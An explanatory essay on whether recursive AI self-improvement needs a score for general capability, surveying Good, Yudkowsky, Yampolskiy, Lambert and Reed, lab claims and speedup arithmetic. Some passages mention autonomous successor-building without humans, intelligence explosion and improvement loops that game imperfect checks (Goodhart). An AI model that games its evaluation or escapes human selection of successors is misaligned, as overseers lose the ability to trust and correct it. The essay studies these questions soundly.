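# Does recursive self-improvement in AI need a reward signal for general intelligence?

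## What self-improvement and reward signals are

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, which are then better at making the next improvement. People described the idea decades before any machine could attempt it. As of 2026, AI agents (language models that run in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a terminal) write much of the code that trains new AI models, and researchers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

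Anything that improves a system needs some way to tell better from worse. This is easy for narrow tasks such as speeding up a program, where the running time can be measured. General capability, the ability to do well over a very wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained for, has no agreed score. Whether recursive self-improvement needs such a score depends a good deal on what people mean by "self-improvement" and "score", and the meaning of "self-improvement" has changed over sixty years.

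### From the ultraintelligent machine to AI that helps with research

The best-known early statement of recursive self-improvement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it doesn't require anyone to measure progress towards general intelligence.

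In an email headed *Re: AI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) claimed credit for the term "seed AI" and described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The AI redesigns itself, then uses its new intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2002) gave a longer account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, where he conceded that a seed AI would at first have to work on small parts of itself, using simple performance metrics that its programmers supplied. Its own understanding would play a larger role only later. Yudkowsky was dismissive of blind trial and error, and described evolution as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero.

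A system that understands the changes it makes to itself still needs a standard for judging them. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) summarises it as a machine that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the rewrite improves future utility. Such a proof is about as full an understanding of a change as possible, but somebody still has to specify the utility.

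In December 2008, Yudkowsky narrowed the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, which excludes humanity inventing farming. He did so in blog posts arguing against the economist Robin Hanson, later published in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Suppose someone asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. It looks like any other programming task, except that the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memories. It can install the new one and take on the next task with a better mind.

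Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects money at a steady rate, *y* = *m·t*. If the investor reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *m·y*, which gives an exponential curve. Yudkowsky did not think such equations described a real AI, and gave an example in which the feedback soon stops. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself, but it gains perhaps 50% in speed the first time and never improves again. Hanson replied that growth had opened up new channels for growth before, so the question was which earlier cases recursive self-improvement resembled.

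*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) classifies self-improvement by a quantity borrowed from nuclear physics, *k*, which is how much further improvement each unit of improvement brings about. If *k* is below one, the process dies out. Taken literally, a *k* of one half turns an initial gain of 1 into a total gain of 2. A *k* slightly above one gives steady growth like that of the world economy, and a *k* well above one gives the intelligence explosion Good described.

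So a loop can apply to itself and still stop producing improvements. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes three kinds of software that change themselves. Some only change their own code, as viruses do to hide. Others improve within a fixed design and soon hit diminishing returns. Only software that gets better at improving itself counts as recursively self-improving. Buying more memory doesn't count, but engineering a faster kind of memory would. Yampolskiy classed human scientists' use of better software tools to build better AI as "indirect" recursive improvement, but doubted that it was really *self*-improvement, since the scientists stayed the same.

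The indirect kind is close to what many people now have in mind. In OpenAI's version, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), AI helps develop more capable AI systems, which can contribute to further advances, while humans set priorities and assess results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) requires a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Under these definitions, the two companies could agree on every fact about their agents and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses Yampolskiy's levels, finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached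 the top one.

### The parts that can improve

"The AI improved itself" is also vague about *what* improved. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) has a table of what researchers have meant by self-improvement, with five axes along which a system might learn. The parts of a modern AI system match those axes fairly well, with one gap.

| Part | What it is | Axis in Weston and Foerster |
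|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The computers, and the low-level programs that keep them busy | Overall code (software only) |
| Training code | The program that feeds data to a model and adjusts it | Overall code |
| Data | The text, tasks and worked examples a model learns from | Training data |
| Weights | The numbers inside a model that training adjusts | Parameters |
| Architecture | The layout of the calculation that uses those numbers | Architecture |
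| Objective | The quantity that training pushes up or down | Objective |
| Evaluation | The tests that people or programs apply to the result | None of its own |

Weston and Foerster's table classifies types of self-improvement by which of five axes they change. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that learns from its own outputs also changes its data, and one that grades those outputs changes its objective as well. Programs that search for new algorithms or architectures change every axis except the data. Only recursive self-improvement changes all five, and Weston and Foerster call it a "currently theoretical vision". The table also has a row for "metaphorical or rhetorical usage", with a question mark under every axis.

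Infrastructure and training code are the easiest parts for an agent to change today. According to Turing Post, OpenAI has used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise production kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on its chips. An agent can also edit its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and memory around the model. AI can change the training data too. Weston and Foerster describe data written by models, and models that judge other models' answers, as standard building blocks at the frontier. Using models as judges also gives AI some influence over the objective. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster thought AI that improves its own architecture and code was still in its infancy, but the part about code has quickly become dated. An agent normally changes the weights indirectly, by changing the code or data and running the training again, rather than by editing the numbers one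 by one.

Humans have kept more control over evaluation than over any other part of AI self-improvement. When Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, the agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself. There is very little work on open-ended recursive self-improvement, which the survey defines as also allowing the system to change the criteria for what counts as an improvement.

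### One improvement loop, step by step

An improvement loop is a cycle of proposing a change, scoring the result, and keeping or discarding the change. Companies now run many such loops, and Anthropic describes a small one. With each new release, staff give Claude the training code for a small model and ask it to make the code run as fast as it can while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks.

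Suppose the original code takes 100 seconds. Claude reads it and proposes a rewrite; that is the proposal. The computer runs the rewrite, the checks pass, and the clock stops at 80 seconds; that is the score. Since 80 beats 100, the rewrite stays and becomes the starting point for the next attempt. The next proposal takes 20 seconds but fails a check, so out it goes, however good the time looked. Then the cycle repeats. (These times are invented. The real results are that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.)

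People made all the judgments about what counts as success before the loop started, when they chose speed as the goal and wrote the checks. If the checks miss something, the loop will keep a fast program that does the wrong thing. Gaps like this are the usual cause of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write the general case as a formula:

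*X*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = *I*⁽ᵏ⁾(*X*⁽ᵏ⁾; *Φ*⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here *k* counts the rounds and is unrelated to the nuclear quantity above. *X* is the thing being improved, in this case the training code. *Φ* is the feedback, in this case the clock and the checks. *I* is the "improver", whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. Improvement is recursive when *I* changes too. In the speed test *X* gets better but *I* stays the same, because faster code for a small model doesn't change Claude. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling an agent "self-evolving" if a fixed updater improves it and "recursive" once experience also revises the updater. If Claude's speedups went into the code that trains the next Claude, and the next Claude then found better speedups, the improver would have changed too. This would take a whole training run and many human decisions, which is why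 people can look at the same company and disagree about whether the loop has closed.

### Loss, reward, verifier, benchmark

Several kinds of measurement can fill the place of *Φ*, and they are easy to run together.

Prediction loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, the error for that piece is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 0.7 when *p* = 0.5. Nearly any text can be used, and no one has to mark the answers.

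A reward signal is a number that a learning system or an improvement loop uses as a measure of how good an outcome was. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the model makes an attempt and receives a reward. The training code then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward attempts more likely.

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an attempt at a task succeeded. It can be a test suite for code, a proof checker for mathematics, or another model that reads the answer and judges it. The result often serves as the reward. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checkers that come with a guarantee and call the rest "judges". This distinction is useful because a judging model can be wrong in ways a proof checker can't.

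A benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring models in some domain. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model gets a real codebase and bug report and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare finished models, but a lab could also train a model to score well on one.

### Three readings of the claim

Suppose an agent has rewritten a lab's training code, and the lab is using the new code to train the agent's successor. A sceptic objects that this won't produce general improvement without a reward signal for general intelligence. The sceptic could mean three different things.

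The objection might be about the training run. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve a score, so one might expect a score that measures only coding to produce only a better coder. A training reward has to be automatic and take little compute, because the training code needs it after every attempt. It is less obvious that the reward also has to be general. Prediction loss measures only how well a model predicts text, yet models trained to lower it learned to translate, summarise and write programs. Whether narrow rewards can also produce broad abilities depends on transfer, which is improvement on untrained tasks that comes from training on other tasks.

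The sceptic might instead mean the score a lab uses after training to choose which of two candidate successors to build on. This selection score can be slow and expensive to produce, since the lab needs it only once per candidate, and a panel of people could supply it. But it has to compare whole systems. Yampolskiy noted in 2015 that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement at all. The proposed solution was an IQ test suited to machines. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* lists an "intelligence-measuring problem" among the intrinsic difficulties of recursive self-improvement, but holds that many small, non-recursive optimisations could still combine into a mild form of superintelligence. Current self-rewriting agents mostly use simpler criteria. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution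 for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* reports that they accept a change based on the model's own judgment or a rise in a single aggregate number.

The last possibility is that "reward signal" loosely means feedback from the real world. A lab could have excellent scores for training and selection, all computed from its own simulated tasks, and its models might still miss things they could learn only from an experiment, a customer or a crashed server. Liu and colleagues distinguish feedback from humans, from the environment and from other AI systems, and the worry here is about loops that rely mostly on the third. Real-world feedback need not be a number, since a model can learn from an engineer's bug report without anyone first converting it into a score for general intelligence.

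An argument can be strong under one of these readings and weak under another. The lack of an agreed measure of general capability makes it hard to choose between successors automatically. It is a much weaker objection to training, since models learn to predict text without such a measure, and it hardly affects world feedback, which arrives whether or not anyone can combine it into a single number. Real outcomes take months to arrive, which is a serious problem for a training reward that has to follow every attempt but a tolerable one for a lab that picks a successor a few times a year.

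## The case that agents writing training code are doing ordinary engineering

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, mutates programs, scores them automatically and keeps the best ones. One of these programs sped up a kernel used to train Google's language model Gemini by 23%. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post that reports the result, treats it as a small example of the recursive loop, since a model improved the code that trains the model. Sceptics accept the speedup but reject that description, because they see the work as the same optimisation engineers have always done on slow code.

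No single person seems to have made the whole case for the sceptical view, so the rough outline below combines several people's work.

1. Training infrastructure is software with testable goals: the code runs, it is faster than before, it has fewer bugs.
2. Meeting those goals makes experiments cheaper, but doesn't tell anyone which of the resulting models is more capable in general.
3. People still choose what counts as better.
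4. Software that speeds up the building of other software, while people choose the aim, is a tool like a compiler or a chip-design program. The gains from such a tool are limited and run out.
5. General self-improvement without those people would need a score for general capability to replace their judgment, and nobody has one.

The conclusion is that agents writing training code are doing ordinary engineering, and that more of the same won't turn into general self-improvement.

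Hardly anyone disputes that infrastructure has testable goals. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes AI tools for research on the performance of computer systems, where a faster program is a better one. On a load-balancing problem, one tool found an algorithm that beat the best known one. The tools also keep testing variations after a breakthrough, when people often stop. But the paper compares the tools to junior researchers, who work best with clear specifications, and predicts that humans will spend more of their time choosing problems.

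That division of labour is the third premise. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) grants that models now help build their successors but objects that people still choose the objectives. Chen and colleagues divide the work that still needs people into checking whether a result is good and deciding what is worth checking. A better verifier helps only with the checking.

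Compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run, are the standard comparison for premise 4. *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI* points out that the Go compiler is written in Go and the Rust compiler in Rust, so each can compile itself. Neither has led to runaway self-improvement. Like Yudkowsky's compiler, the one in Yampolskiy's example soon stops improving itself. It gains perhaps 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

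*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that recursion produces many candidates but no criterion for choosing among them. In chess, the rules provide that criterion by determining who won. In broad self-improvement, the evaluator itself may have to improve, and there would have to be a way to judge whether it had.

### Earlier versions of the argument

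Yampolskiy pointed out that general software can gain in one area and lose in another. In an invented example, program A scores 80 at chess and 60 at poker, while program B scores 60 at chess and 80 at poker. If chess gets 60% of the weight, A scores higher overall, by 72 to 68. If poker gets 60%, B leads by the same margin. The ranking depends entirely on the weights, which somebody has to choose. Yampolskiy added that even with an agreed range of tasks, a system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knew how to do. But a simple proof checker can check a proof it could never have found, so this problem is worst in areas that have no such checker.

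Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, went further in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, by denying that general intelligence exists. The essay argues that a problem-solving algorithm makes sense only relative to a specific problem, and that the "no free lunch" theorem shows no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. If so, no score for general capability is possible, because there is nothing for it to measure.

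Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The reply uses a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession: after *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads next is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

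After 72 heads and 26 tails, the rule also gives 73%. It soon does about as well as the fixed predictor on a coin with that bias, and far better on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. This makes it the more general predictor in any world where coins have biases. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible sequence, and most of those have no pattern, unlike the world we live in.

I think this defeats the claim that "general" is meaningless, but it doesn't supply the missing score. Yudkowsky claimed only "an informal ordering" for "large enough milestones", such as the gap between Laplace's rule and a human. A lab choosing between two candidate successors needs to detect much smaller differences, between models that are each better than the other at some things.

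Chollet's other argument, which doesn't depend on what intelligence is, was about bottlenecks. In *François Chollet*, an interview excerpt from AI Podcast Clips, Chollet agrees that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't explode, because speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The main example is science, whose results feed back into better research tools. *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) had already argued that scientific progress stays linear even though the number of scientists grows exponentially.

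Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite being full of bottlenecks. The MIRI reply also offers a guess that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but did no new physical experiments, progress might speed up fifty-fold. Bottlenecks would have removed 95% of the gain, and the acceleration would still be enormous. The fifty-fold figure is only a guess, but a bottleneck argument without numbers can't rule it out.

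In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang disputes the assumption that intelligence can improve itself step by step. He imagines a person with an IQ of 300 working out how to raise someone's IQ to 350, and that person then working out how to reach 400. If intelligence worked like that, we should already see the easier steps happening at lower IQs, but people with IQs of 130 can't raise anyone's IQ from 70 to 100.

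The analogy fits software less well than it once did, because engineers (and now agents) change training code and train new models all the time, while nobody can edit a brain and run it again. Chiang's more modest point about the burden of proof still holds. Defining an ultraintelligent machine is no reason to believe that anyone can build one. Chiang also anticipated the comparison with tools, arguing that hardware and software are powerful aids to innovation but that the innovation comes from the billions of people who use them.

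### Lambert on narrow research and many metrics

The most detailed current version of this case comes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and began with a 2025 essay in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. *State of play of AI progress* disputed a forecast that AI would speed up AI research as much as a hundredfold within a few years. Training a language model isn't a closed problem like Go, where the game was the program's entire world and the rules decided who had won. Some parts of training are easy to verify, such as lowering the loss or pushing more text through the model, but Lambert didn't think those parts were what limited progress. While building the open model Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert called this a lucky find that no one could have reached through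 step-by-step optimization.

Three essays from 2026 develop the argument. The first, Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, says recursive self-improvement would need a closed loop, improvements that grow with each model, and no buildup of friction. Lambert expects friction to defeat all three conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One source of friction is that agents can automate only a range of research that is too narrow. They can already lower a small model's test loss, as Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project does, but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. Scores in reinforcement learning environments are tied more closely to particular abilities. With those, Lambert worries about the next step, from models that are better at some tasks to models that are better at building models.

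Improving a model on many metrics is also harder than improving it on one. After a model has learned to predict text, a lab puts it through post-training, which shapes how it answers and which tasks it does well. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. An agent told to raise the coding score can try changes until the score goes up. But if a change also makes the model worse at writing and slightly better at mathematics, the agent can't decide whether to keep it from the coding score alone. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out because they can make many ideas work together despite such trade-offs.

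Lambert also recalls the excitement around AutoML, which used automatic search to find better model architectures and settings but never changed Lambert's own job as a PhD student. This is weaker evidence, because AutoML programs searched among options that people had specified, while a coding agent can read a paper and write something new. Lambert accepts that language models will go further than AutoML, but doubted in that essay that they would replace top researchers soon.

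More agents won't necessarily help. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, and some people can keep thirty or forty busy, but very few could think up three or four hundred useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar things. These limits challenge forecasts like the one in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), which predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI joins it. Agents that assign work to other agents would ease the shortage of tasks, though Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem.

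The last friction is money and office politics. Lambert estimates that the early, local optimisations take less than $1 million of computing a day. Experiments on whole frontier models take billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Lambert doubts that any company will leave those entirely to its agents.

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were running thousands of agents at once. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) accepted that designing and running experiments could soon be ten times faster, but did not accept that coming up with hypotheses or building intuition would speed up as much. In a podcast discussed in the essay, John Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill said five to ten, because people would still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next. Lambert wrote that foundational breakthroughs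 that take imagination would be evidence for changing the forecast.

Lambert (2026) concedes the most in the October essay, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicting that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run them. This work has goals that are easy to measure: tokens (pieces of text) processed per second on each GPU, calculations per token, and cost per answer. But Lambert argues that this won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". Lambert also finds it reasonable to expect that pretraining research will be automated in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models.

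Choosing an architecture goes well beyond fixing bugs, so by October Lambert had replaced the distinction between engineering and research with one between improving the present kind of model and inventing the next kind, such as one that keeps learning after its release. The resulting claim is much narrower than "agents only write the plumbing". It is also harder to test, because nobody has said how different a model must be to count as a new kind. A model of the present kind could also become far more capable without becoming a new kind.

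### How much faster coding speeds up research

Lambert illustrates the limits on parallel agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of a job becomes *N* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same formula for work that people share with AI agents. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 hours and the whole project takes 64, a speedup of 1.56. Even if the coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so further gains in coding speed could raise the project's speedup to at most 1.67.

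*AI's most important number has never been measured* notes that the maximum speedup is fivefold if a fifth of the work has to stay human, and tenfold if a tenth does. The published estimates of that fraction come from studies of how people currently spend their time, which don't measure the minimum amount of human work required. For example, a researcher who now spends 60 hours on things other than coding might hand over 30 of them next year.

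The formula also assumes that researchers keep working in the same proportions. When code takes almost no time to write, they may write much more of it, for instance by testing ten variants of an idea instead of thinking for a week about which to test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a formula from economics called Cobb–Douglas, which allows for this shift. If researchers produce *M* times as much code and no more of anything else, their output is multiplied by *M*^β, where β is the share of time previously spent coding. If that share was half and they now produce eight times as much code, research output is multiplied by 2.83, compared with 1.78 under Amdahl's law.

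| Share of research time spent coding | Amdahl: coding 10 times faster | Amdahl: coding takes no time | Cobb–Douglas: 10 times as much code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.51 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 | 6.31 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10.00 | 7.94 |

Cobb–Douglas sets no ceiling on output, which probably overstates the gains here, because extra code is useful only if the lab can run it. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered an extreme case in which each employee had thirty digital copies, each thinking thirty times as fast, providing 900 times the mental labour. A key takeaway was that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

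Ordinary software companies offer a rough comparison. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed in September 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the code for many teams. These teams ship moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, because people can hand over any task they can specify but are left with the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify. He calls the precedent "no guarantee". Unlike a company that sells accounting software, an AI lab gets better programmers when its product improves, which weakens the comparison.

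### What the "self" is

Whether that difference makes an AI lab's progress *self*-improvement depends on what counts as the "self", a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If it is the model, an agent that rewrites training code hasn't improved itself. If it is the whole lab, including its staff, agents and computers, then the lab was improving itself long before agents could code, and the phrase is much less dramatic.

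Salvaggio's main objection is that progress in coding doesn't show that models are improving in the other ways they would need to build better successors. Salvaggio calls the coding gains real, but they are unsurprising, because labs train models on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and coding is one of them. A closed loop of agents that all had the same training might repeat and amplify what is already there.

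Salvaggio supports this with an experiment from summer 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and at recognising when an approach had failed and they needed to start over.

This supports the premise that people still choose what counts as better, but only for the models in the experiment. Narayanan cites similar limits from his own group's research but declines to rely on them because they could soon disappear. The experiment also provides little evidence about the lack of a score for general capability, because an agent that won't abandon a dead end has poor judgment about one research question, and people judge such questions without a general score.

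### The reply that cheaper experiments compound

Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement has begun can accept nearly all of this. Even if agents only make the code faster and people pick the goals, faster code allows more experiments for the same money. More experiments help people find better models, those models write faster code, and the cycle repeats. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive improvement broadly, as a loop that can run through people, agents, automated evaluators and computers, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The paper adds that neither greater AI involvement nor the involvement of people settles whether this is happening.

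This is the strongest objection to the engineering argument, specifically to premise 4, that the gains from a tool are limited and run out. Yampolskiy's compiler gains 20% and then 3%, or about 24% in total. Suppose instead that each new generation of models lets a lab run 25% more experiments per dollar than the one before. After four generations the lab can run 2.4 times as many experiments per dollar, and after ten, 9.3 times as many, whether or not the agents are called "tools".

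Faster coding alone can't produce that series. If coding is 40% of the work, Amdahl's law caps the total speedup at 1.67 times, however many generations of agents contribute. For gains to compound, either computing must also get cheaper or agents must take over more of the research, which raises the cap. Lambert predicts both. *Lossy self-improvement* described infrastructure gains as "fixed improvements" in the rate and scale of experiments, but in the October essay Lambert expects gains across the whole stack to compound and the cost of a given level of model intelligence to fall nearly exponentially for some years. Lambert expects labs to use up the easy savings in a few years, as they approach the limits of existing chips. After that, designing chips and models together could bring further orders of magnitude of improvement, but more slowly.

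So the disagreement over premise 4 is partly about how long the gains last, and calling the work "engineering" doesn't settle that. The reply doesn't affect the second and third premises, because people still have to rank the models that cheap experiments produce. It does make the missing score less important, because a lab whose staff choose a successor a few times a year can compound its gains without one. The lab would need the score if it wanted to choose successors without those people, or if their judgment became the slowest step. The latter could happen, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that one of the real bottlenecks is the time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

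Lambert's point that progress takes more and more resources answers the reply better than the comparison with compilers does. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware translate into only linear gains. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much computing as the last, and agents make computing about 3.2 times more efficient every year, a lab takes one step every two years indefinitely. Its progress doesn't speed up, even though its efficiency compounds. Progress would speed up only if each generation of agents improved efficiency at a faster rate than the one before.

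## The case that the signal must come from the world outside the lab

AI agents might take over all of AI research, with each generation improving on the last at a faster rate. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Many people who expect this also expect AI that beats humans in every field to follow soon after. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doesn't think such AI would follow quickly.

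Lambert and other sceptics stress that nobody has a score for general capability. Reed argues that the scores that matter exist outside the data centre, such as whether a restaurant makes money, a candidate wins or a drone hits its target. Agents in a data centre cut off from the economy would never see these results, so they would have to improve models against the lab's own tests. Scores on those tests would keep rising while ability in the outside world lagged behind, which is the "Goodhart Singularity" of Reed's title. Reed still expects superintelligence, but only as fast as companies put AI to work.

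### Practice, and the records it leaves

The argument starts from the claim that models get good at the tasks they are trained on. Reed's evidence is jaggedness, meaning that a model can be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look easier. Models that outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam have lost at tic-tac-toe. This is easier to explain if each result depends on what was in the training data than if one general ability lay behind them all.

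Reed also points out that much of labs' current progress in adding abilities comes from reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a built-in score. Mechanize, a company that builds them, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone can reach superintelligence by spending a week on each failure.

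The labour alone isn't much of an obstacle, though. Ten thousand such patches would take about 200 engineer-years, and automated engineers could do that quickly. Reed's argument works only if those engineers also wouldn't know what to put in the environments.

That claim rests on the difference between describing a task and doing it. Code is text, so the code online is a record of programmers' work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds advice and commentary. Reed writes that there is no GitHub for closing a funding round or negotiating with the Houthis, and compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the card game Dominion without being much good at playing it.

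To show how much this matters, Reed imagines that the internet had never existed and asks how far AI coding would have got with today's researchers and computers. Reed guesses that it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing code, and that most other tasks are in that position now.

The AlphaZero comparison also supports the other side, because AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from playing against itself, without any records of human games. For training an AI to handle funding rounds, the lack of a realistic investor to practise on is a bigger obstacle than the lack of an archive of old negotiations.

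A common reply is that future models will be far more sample-efficient, meaning they will learn more from each example. Reed answers that greater efficiency helps only if there is some data to learn from. A model that is a thousand times as efficient would learn as much from 50 examples as today's models learn from 50,000, but it would still need the 50. Reed is fairly confident, for instance, that no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine.

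Some relevant data usually exists. Aerodynamics and reports from the front both bear on drone design, and Reed accepts that current AI could help people design better drones faster. Reed doubts that a future Claude could design a superior drone from start to finish without advice from soldiers or seeing its first prototypes crash. A very efficient learner would presumably need fewer crashes than a human team, so efficiency helps once there is some contact with the world.

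### Why simulation might not be enough

If real practice is slow, a lab could try to simulate it. Reed sees two problems with this.

One problem is grading. Suppose Claude 8 invents a training method and has to test whether it would make Claude 9 better at becoming president. It can only use a benchmark such as "Become-POTUS", written by someone who didn't know how to measure that skill. Even in coding, where tests are unusually good, Reed notes that maintainers would reject almost half of the benchmark solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed credits the writer Scott Alexander with the logical conclusion that the only informative "RestaurantBench" is opening a restaurant.

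Reed calls the other problem more fundamental and more speculative, and describes it as "basically a Hayekian point". The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that market prices draw on knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central planner could collect. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. Applied to AI, the argument is that people reveal what they want by choosing, so there may be no fact about a product's success to collect before it is on sale. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't generate this data.

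Suppose a restaurant plans to sell a dish for £20. A model simulates 10,000 local diners, and 30% of them buy it. The simulated diners' tastes come from the model's existing assumptions about diners. If only 10% of real diners would pay £20, simulating ten million more diners would reduce the random error in the 30% estimate but leave the mistaken assumptions behind it unchanged. Only real customers' choices can correct those assumptions.

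This is a good argument about tasks whose success depends on other people's choices. It doesn't cover a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which is also on Reed's list of things that a sealed data centre won't work out. Whether a drug works depends on biology, and finding out doesn't require a market. It does require a trial, because nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough, but that need could shrink as knowledge improves.

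The Hayekian argument also applies to human founders. Nobody has sales figures for a restaurant that hasn't opened, yet a person who has run five restaurants will usually make better guesses about the sixth than a beginner, because past choices are evidence about future ones. So the argument gives a reason to think that a superhuman restaurateur would need *some* real customers, but it doesn't establish whether it would need them for a week or for ten years.

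### Patel on building in skills one by one

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had made part of this case five months earlier. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human work isn't close.

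Patel thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace, but accepted that for using browsers and terminals, teaching a model once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy learn in every office. A biologist had told Patel about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification is a textbook problem and a model could easily learn it. Patel thought this missed the point because each lab prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a training pipeline for every small task in every lab. Human workers are valuable because they can learn these tasks without one.

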